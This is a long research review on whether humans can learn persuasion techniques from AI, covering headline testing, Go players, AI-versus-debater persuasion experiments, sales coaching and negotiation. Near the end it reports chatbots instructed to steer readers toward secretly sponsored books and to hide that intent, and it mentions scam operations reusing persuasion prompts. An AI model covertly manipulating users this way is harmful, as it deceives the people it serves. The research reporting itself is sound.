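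The two standard protections are the Bonferroni correction and holding back some of the data. The correction divides the threshold by the number of ideas tried, so with 100 features each one has to pass at 0.05% instead of 5%. Matias and colleagues randomly split their archive into 4,873 tests for exploring, 22,743 for confirming and 4,871 in reserve. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) used the exploratory part and earlier research to form hypotheses, which they published before testing them on a much larger part of the data. According to Matias's summary, headlines got more clicks when they were longer, used negative emotion words or included pronouns like "I", "she" and "they", and fewer when they included "we".

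A rule that survives this kind of test can still have an effect too small for anyone to notice. Robertson and colleagues (2023) found that each extra negative word in an Upworthy headline raised the click rate by 2.3% on average, according to PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*. That would raise a click rate of 1.5% to about 1.53%. A single test would need around two million readers per headline to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a writer could follow the rule for years without being able to tell whether it worked.

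### Asking a language model for the rule

In studies like these, researchers decide which features to look for, but language models can now suggest features themselves. In *Words that Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) combined language models, other machine learning and psychology experiments to generate readable hypotheses from more than 60,000 headlines. They then tested some of the hypotheses on separate data from 1,600 A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts.

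Describing physical reactions increased engagement, and focusing on the positive side of human behaviour reduced it. References to multimedia, such as videos and GIFs, significantly increased engagement in one domain but significantly reduced it in another, so advice based only on the first domain would have been wrong for writers in the second.

The most obvious way to use a language model is to show it some winners and losers and ask how they differ, but it can only consider a limited number of examples at a time. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, instead looked for numerical patterns in the whole dataset first and used the language model only to name them. For headlines, the procedure went like this:

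1. Software turned each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. Two sparse autoencoders, a kind of small neural network, then re-described each headline using 288 features, with at most 12 active at once. This limit tends to produce features that match ideas people recognize, such as surprise.
2. A regression picked the 20 features that best predicted which headline in a pair got the higher click rate.
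3. For each of these features, GPT-4o read ten headlines that activated it strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and wrote a phrase that fitted only the first group. It did this three times, and the researchers kept the phrase that matched the feature best on further examples.

Movva and colleagues also worked out how much a rule can lose when someone puts it into words. Let $S$ be how much more often headlines win when they have a feature than when they don't. Then

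$$S(\text{phrase}) \ge S(\text{feature}) - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the phrase fits the feature. For rare features it is roughly the larger of two error rates: the share of headlines that activate the feature but don't fit the phrase, and the share that fit the phrase but don't activate the feature. Suppose headlines with a feature win 16 percentage points more often. If the larger error rate is 5%, the phrase is worth at least 11 points. If it is 20%, the formula guarantees nothing, and only a test of the phrase itself will tell.

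Small differences in wording can determine whether a rule works. In the same researchers' data on restaurant reviews, one feature had two candidate descriptions. "Mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variation in star ratings. A vaguer description, about management trying to respond to a problem, explained almost none.

Fifteen of the system's 20 phrases were still significant after a Bonferroni correction when tested on about 4,400 pairs of headlines that the system had not seen. Another method, which asks a language model directly, produced three significant phrases out of 20. Headlines did better if they mentioned surprise, embarrassing situations or a woman's personal journey, and worse if they asked the reader a question, mentioned politics or described efforts that help a community.

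This is a good success rate for rules, but the rules don't predict much. The researchers measured prediction with AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Single phrases scored between 0.51 and 0.58, and all 20 together scored 0.69. The five rules from Batista and Ross together scored 0.59 on the same pairs. Each pair consisted of the best and worst headlines from a test, which should be easier to tell apart than two average ones. Upworthy randomized whole headlines rather than surprise or embarrassment separately, so some of the phrases may only accompany whatever attracted the clicks.

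Movva and colleagues estimate that their method can analyse 200,000 restaurant reviews in about 20 minutes for about a dollar, and their code is public. An organization with a large log of messages and responses could produce its own list of candidate rules in an afternoon. A bigger log may not add many more rules. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), which describes AI agents that propose and test hypotheses about text, reports that the number of valid hypotheses grows slowly with the size of the dataset.

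### House rules in newsrooms

Newsrooms were turning test results into rules before any of these methods existed. For *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) interviewed ten people who worked with headline tests, nine at publishers and one at a company that sells testing tools. The interviewees described shared best practices that tests had largely revealed or confirmed, such as including striking quotes and numbers, naming important people, and starting explanatory headlines with "how" or "why". One interviewee said that testing was as much about training junior writers as about the data, because showing them what succeeded and failed taught them to write better headlines before they started a story.

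That is transfer in the strict sense, since the junior writer keeps the rule when the testing tool is gone. Some newsrooms had cut back on testing, partly because their best practices seemed stable and further tests added little, but a rule will also seem stable if nobody tests it any more. The interviews show that people learned rules from tests, but not whether the trained writers then attracted more readers.

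The rules can also reach people who have never run a test. Taboola's *How Gannett's Innovative Headline Testing Benefits Local Audiences* describes how editors at the newspaper company Gannett turned results from its larger sites into presentations and training for hundreds of others, some of which had too few visitors to run useful tests. (Taboola supplies the testing software, so it has an interest in the story.) Upworthy's rivals learned without any training materials. Matias and colleagues recount that many publishers adopted headline styles like those of Upworthy's most successful stories, which anyone could read on Facebook. In 2016 Facebook changed its ranking software to show people fewer posts in those styles, so the rule became less effective for writers who had learned it from Upworthy's success.

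Headline length shows how unreliable such rules can be. Chartbeat, which sells headline testing, analysed around 100,000 tests in *The Enhanced Art of Writing Headlines* and warned publishers that short headlines do worse. *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) analysed 140,918 tests from Chartbeat's system and found that shorter headlines did slightly better. Longer headlines won in the Upworthy study by Gligorić and colleagues, but shorter ones won in a study that Nieman Lab (2024) reported. The correlation in the 2021 analysis was only −0.02, so any effect of length may be small enough that its apparent direction depends on which sites and years a researcher studies.

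Other rules did little better in that analysis. Of the features a writer could deliberately use, the word "this" had the strongest correlation, at 0.05. A model using the text and some information about the site picked the winner of a two-headline test 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hagar and colleagues also found that when publishers tested the same two headlines more than once, the winner changed in 26% of cases, which suggests that no rule about wording alone could be right much more than 74% of the time.

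The typical winning headline had a click rate 23% above the average for its test. Luck will have inflated that figure somewhat, since some headlines won by chance. But the gain is still far larger than any single writing rule produced, which is why Hagar and colleagues recommend that newsrooms keep testing. They also warn that ineffective rules can spread because editors treat test results as objective. A headline writer who knows the rules but can no longer run tests has therefore probably lost most of the advantage.

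### Prompts need no translation

With a chatbot, someone can write the rule first, as an instruction in ordinary language, then give it to the model as a prompt and measure how persuasive the model becomes. If the instruction works, an employer could copy it unchanged into a staff handbook, because it is already in words that people can read.

Some prompts read like instructions for a human writer. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) includes a prompt for generating Upworthy-style headlines with a choice of strategies. The "curiosity" strategy is to "withhold a key detail to create curiosity without being misleading", an instruction an editor could give a trainee. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) instead prompts a model to describe the audience. The model reads pairs of headlines, with the winner first, and writes two or three sentences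 on the kind of reader whose clicks produced those results, including what puts that reader off. A human copywriter could use that description as easily as a model could.

The persuasion prompts from the Levers study are just as readable, and Hackenburg and colleagues published them in full. If a scam compound kept a collection of tested prompts for its chatbots, it could also use the collection as a training manual for its staff.

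But an instruction can be easy to read and still teach a person very little. The basic prompt in the Levers study would teach a person nothing, yet it produced about four-fifths of the information prompt's effect. That share of the effect came from what the models already did when told to persuade, which neither prompt describes.

### Patterns that nobody has put into words

Most of what a trained model has learned about persuasion is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone with a copy of the Levers reward model could use its scores to choose messages, which would be assistance. But the scores come without reasons, so that person couldn't learn the model's method from them.

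In a 2021 analysis of headlines by Hagar and colleagues, embeddings contributed more than ten times as much to the model's predictions as all the named features combined, including length, sentiment, surprise and individual words. The researchers knew of no way to interpret the individual numbers in an embedding. Sparse autoencoders have since made part of this information readable, but they lose some of what predicts clicks. When Movva and colleagues replaced headline embeddings with autoencoder features, the AUC fell by 0.08, the largest drop at any step, before GPT-4o had tried to name any features. The loss varies with the material. On speeches from the US Congress, describing the selected features in words did not reduce accuracy.

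The same approach could probably extract rules from a persuasion reward model. Every turn of a conversation produces a set of scored drafts, much like a headline test with a dozen entries, but the scores don't depend on which readers visited that day. The rules would describe what the reward model scores highly, including any mistakes it has learned. To find out whether they also describe what persuades people, someone would have to give them to new persuaders in another experiment.

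## Can people use what a persuasive AI does?

The clearest cases of people learning from a machine come from board games. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line from the edge of the board that Go players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the operator had misplaced the stone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, as saying that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences people had refined over centuries, then replaced some with its own. Top players now study the replacements and use them in competition.

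Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how much professional Go players improved, using more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, a program stronger than any human estimated how much of their chance of winning the player lost by not making the program's preferred move. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players then lost about 0.6 percentage points less than before on an ordinary move, and about 1.1 points less on a move that made the game differ from every earlier game on record.

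Players seem to have learned something general enough to use in unfamiliar positions. Memorizing the program's moves can't fully explain the improvement, because quality rose even among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, and by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before.

Watching AlphaGo win was probably not enough to make professional Go players better. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found that the improvement came after October 2017, when open-source Go programs appeared. Until then, players had only records of AlphaGo's games. The new programs showed the estimated chance of winning after any move and how the AI would answer it. The study can't isolate the benefit of seeing the AI's reasoning,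 because the programs also let players practise on positions from their own games, and a year and a half had passed since AlphaGo's victory.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the outcome in one part of the board depends on the others in professional games since 1980. This dependence began to rise in about 2008, well before AlphaGo, when weaker Go programs were improving. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. Professionals still make more errors as fights accumulate in the later middle game, while a mixed group of AI engines seems to have kept its error rate low throughout. Professionals may therefore have adopted a more machine-like style without the machine's ability to handle the positions it produces.

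In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues deliberately taught four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. They searched AlphaZero's internal workings for concepts new to human players, gave the grandmasters puzzles based on those concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new puzzles. The grandmasters improved, but four players is a very small sample, and practice with that sort of puzzle may account for some of the gain.

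### Three conditions for learning from a machine

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that people will adopt and keep a machine's strategy if they rarely find it on their own, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better than what they already do.

To test this, they built a game with a counterintuitive best strategy. Each player made ten moves through a network of linked nodes, and each link added or subtracted points. Always taking the largest immediate gain earned at most 2,000 points. Accepting three early losses of 50 opened up links worth 400 each, for a total of up to $7 \times 400 - 3 \times 50 = 2{,}650$. A simple AI learned this strategy in about five minutes of training. Only one of the 600 people who played in groups without any machines discovered it.

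The experiment had 1,155 participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation and none after that. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one of them as a teacher, and watched and copied that player's moves. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

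In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people learned the strategy in every later generation. In the other six, at least one person in the second generation learned it, but it then died out. By the last generation, whose teachers were all human, the mixed populations still scored about 229 points more than the human-only ones. About 30% to 50% of people in the mixed populations could also describe the strategy in writing.

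Being able to see the scores mattered a good deal. About 87% of people chose the highest scorer available as their teacher, and in the first round of learning that was usually a machine. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated populations in which the strategy was hard to pass on and scores were noisy or largely ignored, the better strategy neither spread nor lasted. The other two conditions were hard to meet in their pilot experiments, because people found simple strategies without help and couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed a long, exact sequence of moves.

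A persuader who wants to learn from a chatbot has no such scoreboard, and the "moves" are whole paragraphs. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some very good persuaders the closest thing to a scoreboard.

### AI against skilled persuaders

Their 2026 study consists of four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems came from several companies and used the information-based strategy that had done best in the Levers study.

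| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
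| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the AI | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The researchers tried hard to give the humans a chance against the AI. To find the tournament performers, they had 1,154 members of the public compete over four rounds and invited roughly the best tenth. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for. Prizes went up to £1,000, and debaters earned about £8.50 more per conversation in bonuses based on how they did relative to the AI.

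The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points in each experiment. In the first two experiments, they outperformed human persuaders on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand.

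There is little sign that any individual human was more persuasive than the AI. The best individual estimate for a human was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. The statistical model behind that estimate pulls extreme results towards the group's average, because a run of good conversations is often luck, so it could underestimate an exceptional persuader. When Hackenburg and colleagues removed this adjustment, 3 of the 318 individual estimates were significantly above the AI, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone could produce.

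Debaters had done better against an older model in *This House Debates AI*. Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of its debates against 20 experienced debaters and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. But the raters judged who had debated better, and debating well is a different skill from changing the mind of the person you are talking to.

### Donations, and what was left months later

For the fourth experiment, which measured donations, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant in the main comparison chatted by text for about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, an AI, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

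The AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. The gap of 10.8 pence has a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 15.1, so there is little doubt that the AI raised more. The canvassers' own effect is far less certain, with an interval from zero to 12.8 pence. Canvassers usually work face to face, but here they communicated only by text, so they couldn't use their voices, their expressions or the awkwardness people feel when walking past them.

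The AI was instructed to use only one technique, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants still rated it above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques in the questionnaire. The largest gaps were for helping people plan how they would act (15.0 points) and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones (12.6 points). The AI may have used these other techniques unprompted. But participants also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, and people who liked a conversation may rate it highly on everything.

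In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back for a follow-up they had not preregistered. About ten months had passed since the typical conversation in the first two experiments, and about five since those in the third and fourth. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially, for AI and human persuaders alike. The people from the fundraising experiment got a new £1 to divide, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave. This fading matters much more to a campaign that starts persuading voters in spring than to a fraudster who takes the money during the conversation.

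### Eight hours with the AI that had won

For the coaching test, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the tool that let them question the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The tool also gave them their first feedback on their performance by showing a number for how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person's opinion. The debaters then went back to persuading strangers, on the same issues and with the same incentives.

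They had clearly noticed what the AI was doing. Their messages were about ten words longer than before (up 19%), and they made 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (up 54%). But their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5), which is too small to distinguish from no change.

This tested transfer because the debaters had to argue without the AI. They argued more like the AI, but with little or no measurable benefit. The amount the AI wrote helps explain why.

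### Three hundred words at a time

Before coaching, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds. The AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. Over six replies, which is a typical conversation, this comes to

$$6 \times 294 = 1{,}764 \text{ words from the AI}, \qquad 6 \times 54 = 324 \text{ words from the debater.}$$

The debater takes nine and a half minutes to produce those 324 words. At the same pace, matching the AI's output would take about 52 minutes. The real gap was probably wider, because conversations with the coached debaters averaged 4.7 turns, compared with 6.5 for the AI.

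Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the AI with the same handicap. They limited its messages to about 51 words on average and delayed each one by around 92 seconds. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to +1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 pp. Their conversations had about the same number of turns, so shorter conversations can't explain the loss.

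The restriction mostly made the AI less informative. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of its argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well understood they felt fell by about 7. They also rated it 7.5 points more humanlike, but that evidently didn't make up for the other declines.

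The researchers conclude that the AI is more persuasive largely because it delivers more information, and the comparison across groups supports this. Among both humans and AIs, groups that made more claims persuaded more. Once the analysis accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no significant difference. The count includes both true and false claims. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

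Still, the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. If 1.6 extra claims was a 54% increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 and only tied with them, so the debaters were more persuasive per claim. Perhaps they chose their facts more carefully, or spent their few words on explaining why a fact mattered. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the restricted AI in their analysis, the estimate also favoured humans, by 1.4 pp at an equal number of claims, though this could be chance.

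The restricted AI's messages were also both shorter and slower than the normal AI's, so this experiment can't show whether an AI that wrote 51 words instantly, or 294 words after a pause, would have kept its lead. This matters for human persuaders, who can prepare long messages in advance more easily than they can think faster. The fundraising experiment had no restricted version, so the evidence that volume explains the AI's success applies only to opinions.

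### How much the coaching result rules out

The coaching test was unlikely to detect the gain that the debaters' new behaviour should have produced, so it doesn't prove that people can't use what a persuasive AI does.

In the Levers study, each additional claim went with another 0.30 pp of persuasion. On that basis, 1.6 extra claims would be worth about 0.5 pp. The restricted AI suggests a more generous figure. Going from 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 pp, and if equal proportional increases have equal effects, a 54% increase is worth

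$$4.2 \times \frac{\ln 1.54}{\ln (37/12)} \approx 1.6 \text{ pp.}$$

Both estimates are rough, since neither study varied only the number of claims. The debaters' gain of 1.0 pp falls between them. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 2.1 pp. So the result fits two views about equally well. One is that coaching did nothing, and the other is that extra facts helped the debaters as much as they help a chatbot, but the debaters couldn't fit enough of them in. The result does make it unlikely that eight hours of coaching could close a gap of 4 pp.

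The test also had no group of debaters who came back without coaching. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters' results with those same debaters' earlier results, so even the 1.0 pp gain might come from having argued the same ten issues before. Eight hours is also short compared with the years Go professionals had with their programs, and the professionals' improvement showed up across millions of moves.

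Coaching might have produced a larger improvement in people less skilled than elite debaters, who already train to produce evidence quickly. A new recruit in a call centre starts much lower, perhaps near the 4.7 pp of the random members of the public, and so has more room to improve. But coaching may not be the cheapest way for an employer to get more persuasive staff. The tournament performers reached 7.2 pp without studying the AI. Some of that came from better pay and practice, but an employer who tries out many people and keeps the best tenth might gain more than one who trains everybody.

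The debaters couldn't paste text or type while they waited for a reply, so they composed every message on the spot. The ban on pasting removed the most obvious way for a person to overcome the speed limit. The debaters knew the issues weeks ahead, so if pasting had been allowed, they could have written 300-word answers to the twenty most common objections and sent each one in a few seconds. Some scam workers already copy and paste prepared messages. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can use prepared answers.

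A library of prepared answers would give a human persuader the AI's volume of material but not its ability to tailor each reply to what the other person has just written. Nobody has measured how much that tailoring adds to persuasion. The technique has transferred if the persuader writes the library after studying an AI. If the AI writes it beforehand, the case falls between transfer and assistance, because the person can keep using the text after losing access to the AI but may not be able to write more.

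Results might also differ in speech. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so someone who does half the talking in a 14-minute phone call says about 1,050 words, more than three times as many as the debater typed. An AI voice can't talk much faster and still be intelligible, so the AI should mostly lose its advantage in number of words. The human would still have to remember the facts, and the listener couldn't reread them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and they point out that voices and faces add other influences, such as rapport.

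### Persuasion and the three conditions

The first condition that Brinkmann and colleagues propose is that people should rarely find the strategy unaided. Information density meets this condition poorly, because competitive debaters already believed that facts persuade. They could mainly learn from the AI how many facts to use, since few people would guess that a stranger will listen to 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and end up more convinced.

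The second condition, that people can learn the strategy, is only partly met. Anyone can understand "give more facts", and the debaters did so within a day, but people can't produce facts at the AI's rate. Cerioli and colleagues' Go players seem to be in a similar position, because the AI's style is more demanding and they have to play it with a human brain.

Seeing that the strategy works is probably the hardest condition to meet. A Go program scores every move, but a persuader usually gets a polite reply and can't tell whether the other person changed their mind or wanted to end the conversation. Even the debaters' coaching tool, which showed them the opinion change for each conversation, gave them very noisy evidence. If changes of opinion vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 points, a debater with 18 conversations, about the average in the first experiment, would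 know their typical effect only to within about 9 points either way. Telling apart two styles that differ by 2 points would take around 1,570 conversations with each.

In the network game, people did well by copying whoever had the best score. In persuasion, copying the top scorer would often mean copying someone who had been lucky. A large employer that records every conversation could collect enough data to find out which style works, but a canvasser or campaign volunteer working alone could not. People who ask for money can at least see whether it arrives, which is a clearer signal than a change of opinion. Even so, the canvassers did not come close to matching the AI after thousands of conversations over their careers.

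Some techniques need hardly any words. In the petition experiments, asking people to plan when, where and how they would act did more to get signatures than piling up information. A person can ask that in one sentence and see straight away whether the other person signs. This technique would be a better candidate for transfer to humans than information density, but the debaters were coached to change opinions, where the amount of information seems to matter most.

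## Have salespeople and negotiators learned from AI?

Large sales teams keep recordings of their calls and records of who bought. Software can search these for habits that correlate with sales, and managers can then teach them to the rest of the team. If human persuaders are learning techniques from machines, sales teams are a likely place to find it.

### From recorded calls to coaching

Call-recording software transcribes each call, marks who is speaking, and measures things such as how much of the time the salesperson talked, how many questions they asked and how early the price came up. It takes each call's outcome from the firm's sales database and compares calls that led to a sale with calls that didn't. The differences become advice, such as asking more questions before mentioning the price, and the software can score every new call against that advice. Some products also let staff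 rehearse. Salesforce's *AI Sales Coaching* describes role plays and practice pitches, followed by feedback from the AI.

Salesforce sells the kind of product it describes, and vendors have an interest in reporting good results. A firm that buys coaching software may also be hiring better staff or spending more on training, and a vendor has little reason to publicize customers whose sales stayed flat.

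In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in detail how to link talk to sales, using text chats instead of calls. Consultants on a Chinese matchmaking platform message parents seeking a partner for an adult child and try to sell them a service costing up to ¥1,688 a year. The researchers had an AI model score 60 of these conversations from 1 to 5 on each of seven qualities. Of the 60, 25 had ended in a verified payment.

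The two qualities clearly associated with payment were drawing out what the parent needed (a correlation of 0.37) and judging when to press ahead and when to pause (0.35). Remembering what the parent had said earlier had almost no association (0.02). The average of all seven scores had a correlation of 0.27, lower than either of the best two, so a firm that coached its staff to raise their overall score would be putting some of its effort into qualities that don't seem to matter.

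A manager could turn those results into a training session the same afternoon, but they are weak grounds for one. A parent who already wants to buy will probably answer more questions, which makes the consultant look better at drawing out needs. With only 60 conversations, the true correlation for that quality could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.57. An earlier pilot with 14 conversations even suggested that better scores went with fewer sales, so a firm relying on it could have coached its staff to do worse. Chen and colleagues traced most of the pilot's result to mixing AI conversations, none of which led to a sale, with human conversations drawn from completed sales.

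### Support agents whose tool stopped working

Customer support provides better evidence on whether workers keep what a tool shows them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during live conversations. Its developers had trained it on past chats, with the best agents' chats labeled. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and their messages became more like those of the best agents.

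Those gains are evidence that the assistant helped agents while they were using it. But agents who had used it for a while still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned something from it. Outages were rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The agents seem to have learned good habits from their colleagues through the AI. Techniques can still spread from a machine to people this way, and a manipulative firm could use it to spread its most effective salesperson's habits. But support work differs from selling, because someone who contacts a support desk wants the agent to solve their problem, whereas a salesperson often has to change the mind of someone who would rather keep their money.

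The best workers may also do worse with AI help. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment with an AI assistant for support agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Agents responded faster. Customer ratings rose most for the fifth of agents who started with the lowest ratings, but fell for the fifth who started with the highest. If a tool makes the best agents worse, a later version trained on their chats will pass on poorer examples to other agents. The study leaves open whether agents learn from the assistant in the long run or lose skills by relying on it.

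### Coaches for people who sell

An AI coach analyses sales agents' conversations with customers and gives the agents feedback, which used to be a manager's job (Weingarden, 2020, *Press Release From the Journal of Marketing*). Because the agents make their next calls themselves, an improvement in their sales would be fairly direct evidence that they have learned something.

In *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (2021), Luo, Qin and colleagues tested AI coaches in a series of randomized field experiments. The first compared the AI coach with human managers. Middle-ranked agents benefited most from having the AI instead of a manager, while the lowest- and highest-ranked agents gained little. According to the researchers, the AI gave the weakest agents more feedback than they could take in, and the strongest agents were the most reluctant to take advice from an AI. When they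 reduced the feedback in a second experiment, the weakest agents improved significantly. In a third, AI and human coaches together did better than either alone. In their summary for managers, *Coaching Sales Agents* (2020), they advise firms to design the AI coach for particular groups of agents instead of giving it to the whole workforce.

The weakest workers gained most from the support assistants but not from the sales coach, probably because a support agent can send a suggested reply without understanding it, while a sales agent has to understand the feedback and remember it on the next call. This would make transfer harder than assistance for the people with the most room to improve. The elite debaters who studied a persuasive chatbot for eight hours also showed no clear gain.

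Because the first experiment compared two kinds of coach, a small gain from the AI may mean that agents learned about as much from it as they would have from a manager, not that they learned nothing. The experiments are good evidence that software can make people better at selling, but they don't show that it taught them anything an experienced manager wouldn't have known. The AI coaches also predate current chatbots, which can explain their feedback and answer questions about it.

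### Negotiators and their coaches

Negotiation is closer to persuasion than support work is, because the two sides want different things. AI coaching has had modest results here too.

In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 267 people to one of three ways of preparing for a conversation with their boss about a raise, a promotion or time off. One group used Trucey, an AI coach that the researchers built on established negotiation theory and that could play the boss in a rehearsal. Another group used ordinary ChatGPT, and the third read a handbook that taught the same theory as Trucey.

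The handbook scored 80 out of 100 for usability, ChatGPT 79 and Trucey 74, but only the handbook's lead over Trucey was statistically significant. Readers of the handbook also gained 0.26 points on a scale of psychological empowerment, which includes feeling competent and able to make a difference at work, compared with 0.04 for users of each AI. The three groups didn't differ significantly on a separate measure of confidence in handling their jobs. Trucey's one advantage was in reducing fear of the negotiation, which fell by 0.19 points with Trucey and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. In interviews, people said they liked being able to look back over the whole handbook, whereas the AIs' advice came in wordy fragments.

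Nobody in this study negotiated, so it can't show which group would have got the raise. But it suggests that once a technique is written down, an AI coach may add little beyond what the document teaches, so a good playbook might be enough to spread a persuasion technique through a workforce.

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind observed 243 people bargaining over coloured chips in groups of three. Players privately valued the colours differently, so a trade could leave both sides better off. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An "advisor" proposed a move that the player could accept or change, a "coach" commented on a move the player had already drafted, and a "delegate" made the move itself.

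After hearing from the coach, only 30.5% of users changed their offer. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck to their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite. Groups with access to the coach or the advisor did no better than earlier groups without AI. Groups with the delegate gained about 8 percentage points of the maximum possible profit, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

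Players showed little sign of picking up the AI's style. With AI help, they proposed trades of 12 or 13 chips on average. When they made an offer without it, they went back to about 10, much like people who had never had the AI. However, in games with the delegate, trades that players proposed by themselves created more joint profit than in the other games (3.1 points compared with about 2.7). Players may have learned from the delegate's bolder offers, or the better bargainers may have chosen to play without it.

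The players had reasons to ignore the coach. Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell them that the AI was better at the game, and waiting for its comments took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn. The AI's advantage was also small. In simulations, all-AI groups captured 59.5% of the possible profit, compared with 53.7% for human groups, so even players who copied it perfectly would have gained only about 6 percentage points. Salespeople who see a colleague's commission double may be more willing to change their habits. The game also rewarded finding trades that suited both sides, so the results are little evidence of how people learn to take advantage of someone.

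### Why a firm might not bother to train people

An employer with an AI that sells well can teach its methods to staff or have it deal with customers directly. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the second option will often be more attractive.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book to receive after the experiment. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, and 22.4% of them picked one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models. When the chatbot only showed sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one. When the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did.

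Warning people and labelling the books as sponsored lowered that figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions lowered it further, to 40.7%, because the chatbot pushed less hard. But very few people could then identify the sponsored books. Participants who had been persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points.

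All three researchers work at Princeton University. They name no funder for the study, and one of them had won a research grant from eBay but reports that none of the money went into this work. The experiment compared a chatbot with a search page, so it doesn't show that a chatbot sells better than a shop assistant. Participants were also choosing between free novels, and steering that choice may be much easier than selling someone a sofa.

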